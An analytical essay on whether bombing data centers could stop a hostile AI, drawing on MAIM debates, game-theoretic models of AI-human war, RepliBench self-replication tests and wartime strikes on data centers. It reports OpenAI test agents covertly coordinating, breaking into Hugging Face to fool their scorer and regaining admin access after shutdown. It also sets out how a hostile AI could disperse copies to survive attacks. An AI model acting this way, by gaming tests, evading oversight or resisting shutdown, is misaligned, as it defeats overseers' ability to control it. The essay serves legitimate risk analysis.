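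The latest version of this case comes from Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He considers what the United States might do if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as preferring sabotage and cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He ranks missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. According to press coverage, he also said that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that bombing them would cross a major threshold in relations with China.

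The headlines made CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) sound more aggressive than its recommendations. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented it as a call to begin preparing drills. The report's summary makes nine recommendations, and the closest to an airstrike is a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, still compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. Mark Beall, an American critic of bombing data centers, calls the idea irresponsible in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* and worries that it is spreading in capitals around the world.

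All these proposals aim to stop people from building something. How much of the reasoning would survive if a hostile AI already existed?

The physical part of the argument applies well to a hostile AI. A missile does the same damage to a rack of chips whether people or an AI control the chips. Concentration makes a Chinese or American project vulnerable, and it would also make an AI vulnerable if the AI depended on the same buildings. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should want new data centers built in remote places, away from important civilian and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Remote sites would be just as useful in a war against an AI.

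Most of the danger in MAIM comes from bombing another nuclear power's property against its government's wishes. If the AI had turned on everyone, that government might ask for help or do the bombing itself, and the risk of nuclear war would be much lower. The risk would be as high as ever if the government denied that anything was wrong, or if the AI had won it over.

MAIM can work by delaying a human project, because people can negotiate in the meantime. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success, and *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on computing as a setback of roughly one to five years. Against an AI that already exists, a delay helps only if people use it to find the remaining copies or to build something that can find them.

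### What the threat of a strike would do

An AI that could be bombed might decide not to fight, and a model from the study of human wars can help predict when. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger ones because he thinks they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants.

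Two sides dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. The AI wins with probability p, so war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. Those amounts add up to 1 − d, so a deal that avoids war leaves an extra d to share, and there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting. In this model, rational enemies go to war only if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

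If humans can destroy the AI's hardware, that lowers the AI's chance of winning a war, p, and raises the share of resources the war would destroy, d. If p was 0.5 and d was 0.2, war would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the AI, and an AI that held only 0.3 of the resources in peacetime would do better to fight. If bombers changed p to 0.3 and d to 0.4, war would be worth only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the AI would do better to keep its 0.3. Humans would have no reason to attack either, because they would have 0.7 in peacetime and could expect only 0.42 from a war. These numbers are invented, but a lower p and a higher d always make war worth less to the AI.

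This works only if the AI knows about the bombers. Suppose d is 0.2 and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war. Those expectations add up to 1.12, which is more than the 1 there is to divide, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks disagreements about who would win are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure, there are no past wars to learn from, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently. He also expects humans to be overconfident, with some leaders treating their own victory as certain. That is a reason for caution if the strike arithmetic looks encouraging.

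A demonstration of what precision weapons can do to a data center might bring the two estimates closer together. Even if it didn't, it could persuade both sides that the war would be more destructive than they had thought. If d rose to 0.4, two sides that each expected a 70% chance of victory would each demand only 0.42, and a deal would be possible again. But a demonstration would also show the AI what it needed to protect.

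Goldstein's idea of focal points matters if deterrence fails. Focal points are limits that both sides can recognize without discussing them, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Human enemies have used them to stop small wars from growing. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so it is unclear what a limited attack on it would look like. People might bomb one data center as a warning, and the AI might see it as the start of an attempt to destroy every copy. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory to create recognizable limits. This would also give them something to lose in a place that bombers could reach.

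This all assumes that the balance of power stays roughly the same, and it probably wouldn't. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more capable, perhaps in sudden jumps. An AI could also use peacetime to harden its sites or spread its copies. Either change would make bombing less effective later, so humans would be tempted to attack while it still worked. One of his examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a weapon.

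Sometimes no bargain can remove the temptation to attack. Suppose that there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1, and that fighting destroys a fifth of any pot at stake. The winner of a war now would take both pots. Humans would win 90% of the time now but only 10% of the time later. If they attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it won't leave them more than 0.28. Waiting is worth at most 1.28, so humans do better by attacking now even if the AI offers them the whole first pot, and an AI that could work this out would have a reason to strike first.

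A treaty would have to stop that shift. It could require the AI to leave its data centers above ground and undefended, which would make the bombers a sort of off switch. Goldstein thinks that bargains over off switches are unusually hard to strike because the side that accepts one gives up power. The AI would be agreeing to remain easy to destroy, and would have to trust humans not to take advantage of that.

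## Whether destroying buildings would stop the AI

Whether bombing data centers would stop the AI depends on what the attackers are trying to achieve. They might want to erase every copy so that the AI could never return. They might settle for reducing the number of copies that can run at once, which would leave the AI in existence but able to do less work. Or they might want to keep it from training a better model. An attack can achieve one of these goals and fail completely at another, and people who make confident claims about bombing data centers often don't say which goal they mean.

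### Erasing every copy

Firing four weapons at each of 200 sites, at the 60% success rate used earlier, would leave about five sites working. The chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 0.6% (0.9744^200). Such an attack would be a major success in most wars, but it would almost certainly fail to erase the AI.

To have a 95% chance of destroying every site, the attackers would have to cut each site's chance of surviving from about 1 in 39 to about 1 in 3,900. If the AI had copies at 2,000 sites, they would have to cut it to about 1 in 39,000, and no air force can promise anything close to that.

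Perfect weapons wouldn't solve the problem either, because the attackers would have to know about every site. If they had a 99% chance of knowing about any given site, they would have only a 13% chance of knowing about all 200. At 90% per site, that chance would be less than one in a billion.

Even these figures are too favorable to the attackers, because the AI's weights survive even when no computer is running them. A drive in a desk drawer gives off no heat and uses no electricity, so neither a satellite nor a power company would detect it.

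Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, reach a similar conclusion about autonomous programs that a state might build to attack power and water systems and then lose control of. They consider a lone model in one data-center rack as fragile as a single robot weapon. But once it has spread copies around the world, defenders have to find every one, and with billions of vulnerable devices online, they may never be certain that they have. Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that moving such large files would give the copies away by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. Their remedies, none of which involves explosives, include tools to detect and disable the agents, and manual controls for waterworks and power grids.

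Erasing every copy of a scattered AI by force looks close to hopeless, but it might not be necessary. A lost drive holding a copy does nothing until someone connects it to a computer that can run the AI. If people controlled every such computer, they wouldn't need to find every drive. That control would take many years of inspections and policing, and bombs would matter mainly for the computers that inspectors couldn't access.

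### What one copy needs

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes in all, so the model fits on it with about half a terabyte to spare. If each running copy needs 10 gigabytes of that spare memory for the text it is processing, one server can run about 50 copies at once.

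A server like that is about the size of a small refrigerator and might use 20 kilowatts, including cooling, which an ordinary office building could supply. These are round numbers, and a future model might need much more or much less, but if its needs were this small, a hostile AI could survive losing nearly everything it had.

Dubber and Lazar think that an agent could manage without even one such server by splitting a model across many ordinary machines in different countries, with spares to replace any that defenders found. They admit that delays, limited bandwidth and the work of keeping the pieces synchronized would slow it down, but they regard these as engineering problems that a determined state might solve within a few years.

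The slowdown could be severe. If each machine had 8 gigabytes to spare, a one-terabyte model would need 125 machines, and the calculations for each word would have to pass through all of them in turn. If every handover took 50 milliseconds, one word would take more than six seconds, and a thousand-word plan would take nearly two hours. A single server in a data center could write the same plan in under a minute. The machines could work on many texts at once, so their total output would suffer somewhat less than their speed, and better methods might reduce the number of handovers. Still, an AI running this way would be much better at surviving than at fighting a fast-moving war.

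### Cutting the number of copies

An AI that only wanted to survive could do it on one server. If it also wanted to run factories, direct robots and watch the sky for bombers, it would need a lot more. Using the same assumptions:

| Servers | Copies running at once | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 megawatts |
| 50,000 | 2.5 million | 1 gigawatt |
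| 200,000 | 10 million | 4 gigawatts |

An AI with ten million running copies would need four gigawatts of power, which is too much to hide in an office building. It would need either a few enormous campuses or hundreds of smaller data centers that would each still use as much power as a town.

Suppose the AI had 1,000 servers at each of 200 sites. The attack that had a 0.6% chance of erasing it would, on average, leave five sites, with 5,000 servers and 250,000 copies, a cut of more than 97%. It would also have a better than 98% chance of destroying at least 190 of the sites. The attack would therefore almost certainly destroy nearly all of the AI's servers without erasing it.

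The job would be easier still if the servers were concentrated at a few sites. If three campuses held 150,000 of the servers and 197 small sites shared the other 50,000, destroying the campuses would remove three quarters of the workforce. Each remaining site would hold only about 0.13% of the original total. A commander trying to erase the AI could never stop, but one trying only to reduce its labor would have good reason to stop well before the end of the list.

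The 97% loss would probably matter less to the AI than it sounds. The AI would presumably keep its remaining copies on the most important work, and 250,000 tireless hackers and persuaders could do enormous damage. If its plan depended on deceiving a dozen officials, the loss might barely affect it. Physical industry would suffer more disruption, because machines need constant attention. If the AI used one copy to supervise each of a million robots, at least three quarters of those robots would lose their supervisor, unless they could work from their own chips. This is another reason why bombing would do more harm to an entrenched AI than to a scattered one.

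The AI could also try to recover by copying its weights onto new servers. Each copy might take only minutes, so the number of copies would rise as fast as the AI could get servers. Destroying the chips is therefore important, because a power cut would stop the copies only until the electricity returned.

### Stopping it from training a better model

A hostile AI might use its computers to design and train a more capable successor, as several writers on AI risk expect. Training has usually been the easiest kind of computing to attack, because developers do it with tens of thousands of chips working closely together for weeks or months.

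The most detailed estimate of how bombing would affect training is a likely delay of one to five years, from the model of attacks on American and Chinese computing. The model assumes rival governments with humans in charge on both sides, but much of the reasoning also applies to a hostile AI.

The calculation starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed to train a given future AI, such as one that could do the work of an AI researcher, or a superintelligence. Effective compute combines the amount of arithmetic the chips can do with the efficiency of the software. If programmers find a method that needs half the arithmetic for the same result, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

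The next step is to project how much computing power each country will have. China's share of the world's total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the calculation assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. Software also improves over time, and faster when researchers have more chips for experiments. The last step is to remove some of the computing power and see how much later the country reaches its target.

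| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the other side's AI |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing computing, once | Very little delay |
| The leading chip fabs and packaging plants | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | A similar peak delay that falls off more slowly |
| Both, and then 90% of new computing every month | The longest delay |

In the first result, losing 90% of its chips delays an AI project surprisingly little, because computing power has been growing so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and plans to double its total every year, and an attack leaves it with 10. If it sticks to its building program, it adds 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second, so it has 110 and then 310 when it would have had 200 and then 400. It stays 90 units behind, but those 90 units are a shrinking share of its total. It reaches 200 units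 about five months late and 400 units less than three months late.

Destroying the chip factories works better because it prevents future chips from being made. There are no more than about ten leading chip fabs and advanced packaging plants. But the attack has to come early. By the time a country has built alarming AI systems, it has already installed most of the chips it needs, and the attacker has to destroy the data centers as well.

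Even the harshest campaign never delayed superintelligence by more than three years if it began in the last year before the other side would have reached it. The campaign would also be huge. A few dozen sites would hold most of a country's computing, and attacking those and the chip supply chain would mean hitting several dozen targets, by a conservative count. Some targets would contain several buildings or power connections that the attacker would have to hit separately.

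The defender can reduce the effect of these attacks. In one version of the calculation, the government takes 90% of the surviving computing power and gives it to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both the data centers and the factories. If only the factories are attacked, the leading company could even end up with more computing power than if there had been no attack.

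These results depend on three strong assumptions. The first is that the country keeps building on schedule. Investors would be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings that an attacker keeps destroying, so the government would probably have to cover the cost. The second is that AI speeds up AI research, which lets the defender make good use of its remaining hardware. The third is that the attacker targets only the computing, not the researchers or the power stations.

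A hostile AI would be worse off than a government in two ways. It couldn't order companies to rebuild its data centers. In the example above, if chip deliveries stopped after the attack, the AI would stay at 10 units. It also might gain little from concentrating its computers on research. A human company would free up a lot of chips by dropping its customers, but an AI at war would probably already be using its chips for its own purposes.

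However, delaying the AI's next training run helps only if it needs a successor to win. Bombing also can't undo what the AI has learned about making software more efficient, and the AI could keep experimenting on its remaining computers. The timing problem is as bad as it is between states, because an attack would do the most good before the AI had built up its hardware, when people would have the least evidence that they needed to attack.

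### Whether the survivors could spread again

If bombs left an AI with a few servers, its future would depend on whether it could get more without help. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills this would take: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. In some tasks, a model has to buy time on a cloud company's computers or get past the kind of identity checks a bank would use.

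In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines, which are the skills an AI would need most if its buildings were bombed.

AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, where they would have to do all of this in order without being noticed. The institute ran simplified tasks in closed environments, often with imitations of real banks and cloud companies. AISI also notes that the tasks test the parts of the process separately. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the parts.

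Suppose that replication takes four steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. It would get through all four only 13% of the time. But if it tried 20 times, and its failures didn't alert anyone or make the next attempt harder, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. So the evidence that is reassuring about a single attempt is much less reassuring about an AI that can keep trying unnoticed.

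The results are also old. In late 2025, most models still failed after the first few steps of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. By the spring of 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could do alone was doubling every few months, and that this growth had sped up. Models have probably got better at replicating too, though these findings don't prove it.

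An AI would need to do more than replicate to keep going. Some researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run complex hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human direction. Without help, such an agent would have to maintain its own computers and software, coordinate its copies, find money and more computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve as its opponents adapted. The researchers suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become possible, based on recent trends in which AI abilities doubled every seven or eight months. They call this extrapolation naive, and the dates may be too late if progress has sped up. They don't expect early versions to escape and support themselves.

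Such an agent has to keep succeeding at all five things on this list, which should encourage anyone who has to fight it. Bombs can help with only some of them, by destroying computers and communications lines. A bank can freeze the agent's account and a cloud company can close its account, without the risk of bombing the wrong building. The researchers suggest disrupting an agent by restricting its access to computing and money, interfering with its network connections, and exploiting weaknesses in the AI itself.

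### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, people had to stop several hundred AI agents that were breaking into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

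Many of the agents had impossible tasks. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were not trying to defeat humanity. METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so the totals are estimates.

The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers and on a cloud machine that someone else was renting, but the agents themselves were running in OpenAI's research environment, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down work on its own systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

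The attack ended in stages. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on July 13. OpenAI got an alert about its own systems on July 19, realized the next day that its agents were probably behind the attack, and began shutting down the test and blocking outgoing connections. By July 23 it had reported stopping all work with that family of research models and locking their weights. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the main model involved.

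Force would have added nothing, because OpenAI owned the computers, its staff could reach the controls, and nobody was trying to keep them out. A missile would have destroyed equipment that the company could turn off, and probably a lot of unrelated work too.

An airstrike would also have come too late, because OpenAI took so long to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, its security staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal system and shut that system down, but the company resumed its cyber tests two days later. By the time OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the attack had been over for a week.

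Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when so many runs stopped on July 12, which fits the idea that a strike can weaken an AI by cutting the number of running copies, even if its weights survive. The stopped runs may not explain the whole drop, though, since METR thinks the agents were also losing interest because they had learned little about the scorer from the attack.

The cleanup also showed how hard it would be to erase every copy. OpenAI was searching its own computers, with full records and nobody hiding anything from it, yet it didn't find and stop another version from the same model family until July 29, six days after reporting the shutdown. Stopping the agents also didn't remove everything they had left behind. On July 19, agents using a different internal model had found some of that material and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

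An attack on this scale might not need much hardware. At 50 copies per server, 700 agents would fit on 14 servers. The attack could have used many more servers, since agents that reason for a long time need more memory, but 700 agents wouldn't need a gigawatt campus. A hostile AI with a few racks somewhere else could still have broken into Hugging Face even if bombers had already destroyed every megacampus in the world.

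Force might have mattered if guards or machines had kept OpenAI's staff away from the computers and their power supply. If the agents had also copied their weights to unknown computers elsewhere, bombing OpenAI's data center would have destroyed the copies people knew about and left the others running.

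## What bombing has done to data centers and factories

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provides evidence of what bombing does to data centers. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers, and missiles and airstrikes hit computing sites in Tehran. These attacks are better evidence than the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI stopped its agents without using force. No AI was defending itself at any of these sites, but the attacks are the closest thing to a test of the target that both sides of this argument care about. Older campaigns against factories show how owners cope with repeated attacks, which the recent cases can't yet show.

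### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, began losing data centers on March 1. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon initially said that unspecified "objects" had struck a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and fire. The fire department then shut off the power, including the site's own generators, while it fought the fire.

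Amazon gave a clearer account two days later, in a statement included in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. It said drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE, and a third drone had come down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

Much of this harm came after the explosions. Firefighters cut the power, and their water got into the buildings. The drone in Bahrain missed but still put the site out of action. Data centers are easy to disable this way because much of the equipment they need is outdoors. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that an attacker can stop a data center by hitting its cooling units or generators, without touching the server halls.

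The strikes also defeated Amazon's usual protection against accidents. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers separate enough that a fire or power failure in one shouldn't stop the others. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, but the standard recovery plans assumed a local failure. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Customers who kept a copy in another country fared much better than those who relied on a second zone nearby.

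Within days, Amazon was urging customers to move their work elsewhere. It was still doing so in September and gave no date for bringing the sites back, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had lost data for good in both countries. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on October 26 that Amazon still hadn't restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. Amazon was replacing the damaged UAE equipment and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

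A handful of drones, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars each, closed these sites for nearly eight months, and the sites were still closed at the last report. But the damage wasn't the only reason the outage lasted so long. Amazon may have been slow to put expensive computers back in a place that Iran was still threatening to attack, and it hasn't said how much of the delay was a choice. An owner with nowhere else to run its computers might have reopened sooner.

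### What Iran claimed

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how far such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment to Kahn on the claim. heise online's *Iran* warned that nobody could verify it and that Fars might have been justifying accidental hits after the fact. The damage to three sites belonging to one company does suggest deliberate targeting, though Iran was attacking many other targets around the Gulf at the time.

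The damage is the same whether or not the hits were accidental, but accidental hits wouldn't show that Iran could pick out a data center and hit it on purpose.

Iran's later intentions are clearer. On March 31 its Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 technology and AI companies, and the next day a strike reportedly hit Amazon's operation in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon wouldn't discuss any specific strike, but EnterpriseAM reports damage to a second Amazon site there in April. The Guard claimed to have "destroyed" the facility, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*.

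On July 21 the Guard said it had again destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, this time with several cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. The Bahrain region was already offline, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports that Amazon's status page showed no new impact. Tom's Hardware later reported the July strike as fact, but the public evidence doesn't support that confidence.

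The Guard may have been boasting. It may also not have known what it had already achieved, since a data center without power can look intact from above. If the July missiles did land, Iran may have used several of them on computers that had been off for months. People attacking a hostile AI would have no company status page to check and could easily make the same mistake.

### The strikes in Tehran

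In early March, Bloomberg reported that the United States and Israel had also struck data centers in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. Two later strikes are better documented, although neither has a running account of repairs like Amazon's.

On March 11 a missile hit a building belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data center, while an Iranian military spokesman quoted in IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) called it a branch. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that the strike destroyed the building while the bank was processing soldiers' pay, and that online banking was down. The missile's effect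 is hard to separate from that of an apparent cyberattack that had disrupted the bank's services the day before.

On April 6 an airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology. An open letter from the university's president (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. A professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, as Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) reported. The center also supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). This may be the closest anyone has come to bombing an AI program. Nobody seems to have published how badly the strike disrupted the platform or how soon it recovered.

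Explosives permanently destroyed some data at Sharif and in Bahrain because it existed in only one place, or in two places close together. A hostile AI would avoid storing its weights that way, but it might still lose any work its copies had done since they last saved it elsewhere.

### German bearings and German oil

After Germany's defeat in 1945, investigators from the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined factory records and questioned the people who had run German industry. The survey's summary report on the European war describes one campaign against factories that failed and another that succeeded.

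The bombing campaign against Germany's ball bearings failed. Nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine needed them, and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. Some 200 American bombers attacked it on August 17, 1943, and in September the plants made only 35% of what they had made before the raid. A second attack, on October 14, again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

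Germany used the time to put one official in charge of recovery, with first call on men and materials, and he spread the work over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and factories drew on their stocks. Recovery was also easier because the bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its old level, despite further raids. The survey found no evidence that the whole campaign had measurably affected essential war production.

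The attack on synthetic oil, which began in May 1944, went very differently. Output from the plants that made fuel from coal fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. German engineers were just as quick to repair these plants, but the bombers kept returning. The survey describes the bombing and repair of Leuna, one of the largest plants, almost week by week.

| Attack on Leuna, 1944 | Recovery |
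|---|---|
| May 12 | Partly running after about 10 days |
| May 28 | Restarted June 3, at 75% of capacity by early July |
| July 7 | Restarted after 2 days, at 53% by July 19 |
| July 20 | Restarted after 3 days, at 35% by July 27 |
| July 28 and 29 | Closed until October 14, with five more attacks in between |

By the end of the war, the Allies had attacked Leuna 22 times, with 6,552 bomber flights and more than 18,000 tons of bombs. Over that period the plant's output averaged 9% of capacity.

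A simple formula helps explain why the frequency of attacks mattered so much. If repairs take R days and the attackers return every T days, a plant works for a fraction 1 − R/T of the time, as long as T is longer than R. With ten-day repairs, a plant loses less than 3% of its output if it is attacked once a year, a third if it is attacked once a month, and all of it if it is attacked every ten days. Leuna was attacked about every two weeks on average, so by this formula it would have run a third of the time. It did much worse because it restarted at part capacity and the damage built up.

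For a site like Amazon's, where R was at least 240 days, a single successful attack would remove two thirds of a year's work, so an attacker could come back much less often. But an owner who expects more attacks will shorten R by storing spare parts and training repair crews, perhaps getting the site running again in weeks. The attacker would then have to keep coming back to undo the repairs, as at Leuna.

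Modern weapons make that race easier to win because they are more accurate. The survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, so most of those 18,000 tons probably hit nothing important. A guided missile usually hits the building it is aimed at, unless the defender jams it or shoots it down.

The two campaigns also differ in what the factories made. An army can stockpile bearings, and machines that already have them keep running, but the army burns fuel every day. A hostile AI's chips are more like the bearings, and its electricity more like the fuel. That favors attacking its power supply, if the attackers are prepared to do so repeatedly.

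### Russian refineries and arms plants

Ukraine has been running a modern version of the oil campaign against Russia, mostly with long-range drones that carry far less explosive than a heavy bomb. The drones can still seriously damage a refinery, because a few tall columns carry out the first stage of separating the crude oil and the plant can't easily work without them.

The campaign reached a high point between August and October 2025. In November, Reuters cited industry sources as saying that the drones had at times knocked out as much as 20% of Russia's refining capacity, but that the amount of oil refined had fallen by only about 6%. Refineries had been running below full capacity before the attacks, so their owners could switch on idle equipment while they repaired what the drones had hit. These figures rely on anonymous sources and cover one stretch of a long war, but they suggest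 that output can fall by much less than a count of damaged sites would imply.

At least one chip factory has been attacked as well. Kremniy El, a Russian firm in Bryansk that makes electronics for weapons, said in January 2025 that it had suspended work after six drones hit its plant. Ukraine had already struck the plant in 2023, so the owner had evidently got it running again. A leading fab that makes AI chips would probably take longer to recover, because its machines are hard to replace and need extremely clean air and almost no vibration.

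Distance protects Russian industry less than it used to. In July 2025 Ukrainian drones reached the Kupol arms plant in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine, and killed three people. An AI couldn't keep its factories safe just by building them far from the front, at least until it had air defenses good enough to stop slow drones.

### Burying a site

The obvious way to protect a data center from drones is to put it under concrete or rock. Officials in the UAE have considered putting data centers underground, and the best evidence on how well that works comes from Iran's nuclear program.

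Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant under a mountain, by most estimates 80 to 90 meters down. In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs weighing about 30,000 pounds each on Fordow and another enrichment site, Natanz. These were the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal, and no other country had anything comparable. A U.S. submarine also fired cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan.

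The Pentagon said the strikes had set Iran's program back by one to two years, while an early assessment from its own intelligence agency had put the delay at a few months. The estimates differ partly because analysts couldn't see inside the buried sites. Satellite images from later in 2025 showed Iran still working on another deep site near Natanz.

Before the attacks, Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been tracking the uranium, could no longer verify where it was. A stockpile that size fits in a few vehicles, so it can survive the destruction of the plant that made it, and model weights are much easier to move than uranium.

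Attackers may be able to damage buried equipment by cutting off its power. Days before American bombers struck Natanz, Israel destroyed the site's above-ground electrical substation and backup generators. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign at that point that Israel had hit the underground centrifuge hall, but it warned that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there.

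A buried data center would have the same weakness to a greater degree. It would need far more electricity than an enrichment hall, and a bunker that used a gigawatt would have to release about a gigawatt of heat through pipes, shafts or cooling towers that reached the surface. An AI could put its own power plant in the bunker, but that would add to the heat. Rock can protect the chips very well, so the owner might recover quickly after replacing the surface equipment, but the chips would be useless until then.

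Owners who can't afford to dig have cheaper options. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM about nets that catch drones, jammers that throw them off course, and much more expensive systems that shoot them down. Companies can also keep spare parts on site. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but expensive, and so weakens the business case for a Gulf data center. A hostile AI wouldn't need to please investors, but concrete, interceptors and months of digging would still take resources it could have used for more computers.

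### Spreading out

The UAE had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. According to EnterpriseAM, which cites Reuters, officials are now considering a network of data centers across the country instead, because it would be harder to disrupt with missiles or drones. The plan isn't final and isn't expected to change the first gigawatt, which is already under construction.

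An attacker would need 200 weapons to hit fifty sites of 100 megawatts each, at four per site. A single campus has many buildings, so destroying all of them would also take a lot of weapons, but knocking out a few shared substations might be enough to shut it down. Dispersal removes that shortcut, but it requires fifty sets of guards, spare transformers and network links. It also makes air defense much harder, because a battery that could cover most of one campus can't cover a country.

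Renting space can hide a company's computers, as distance can. UNN notes that Microsoft and Google rent from local operators in the Gulf more often than Amazon does, which makes them less obvious targets. An AI that rented computers under a false name would have the same advantage without having to build anything.

### How an AI might cope differently

In all these cases people owned the sites and people repaired them, so the comparison with a hostile AI is loose in both directions.

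An AI could probably move faster than Amazon's customers did. Many of them had to copy their records, rebuild their systems and redirect their traffic by hand, and some were too late. An AI that kept its weights in several countries could start new copies within minutes wherever it had free servers. Losing one data center for eight months would, at most, leave it with fewer running copies during that time.

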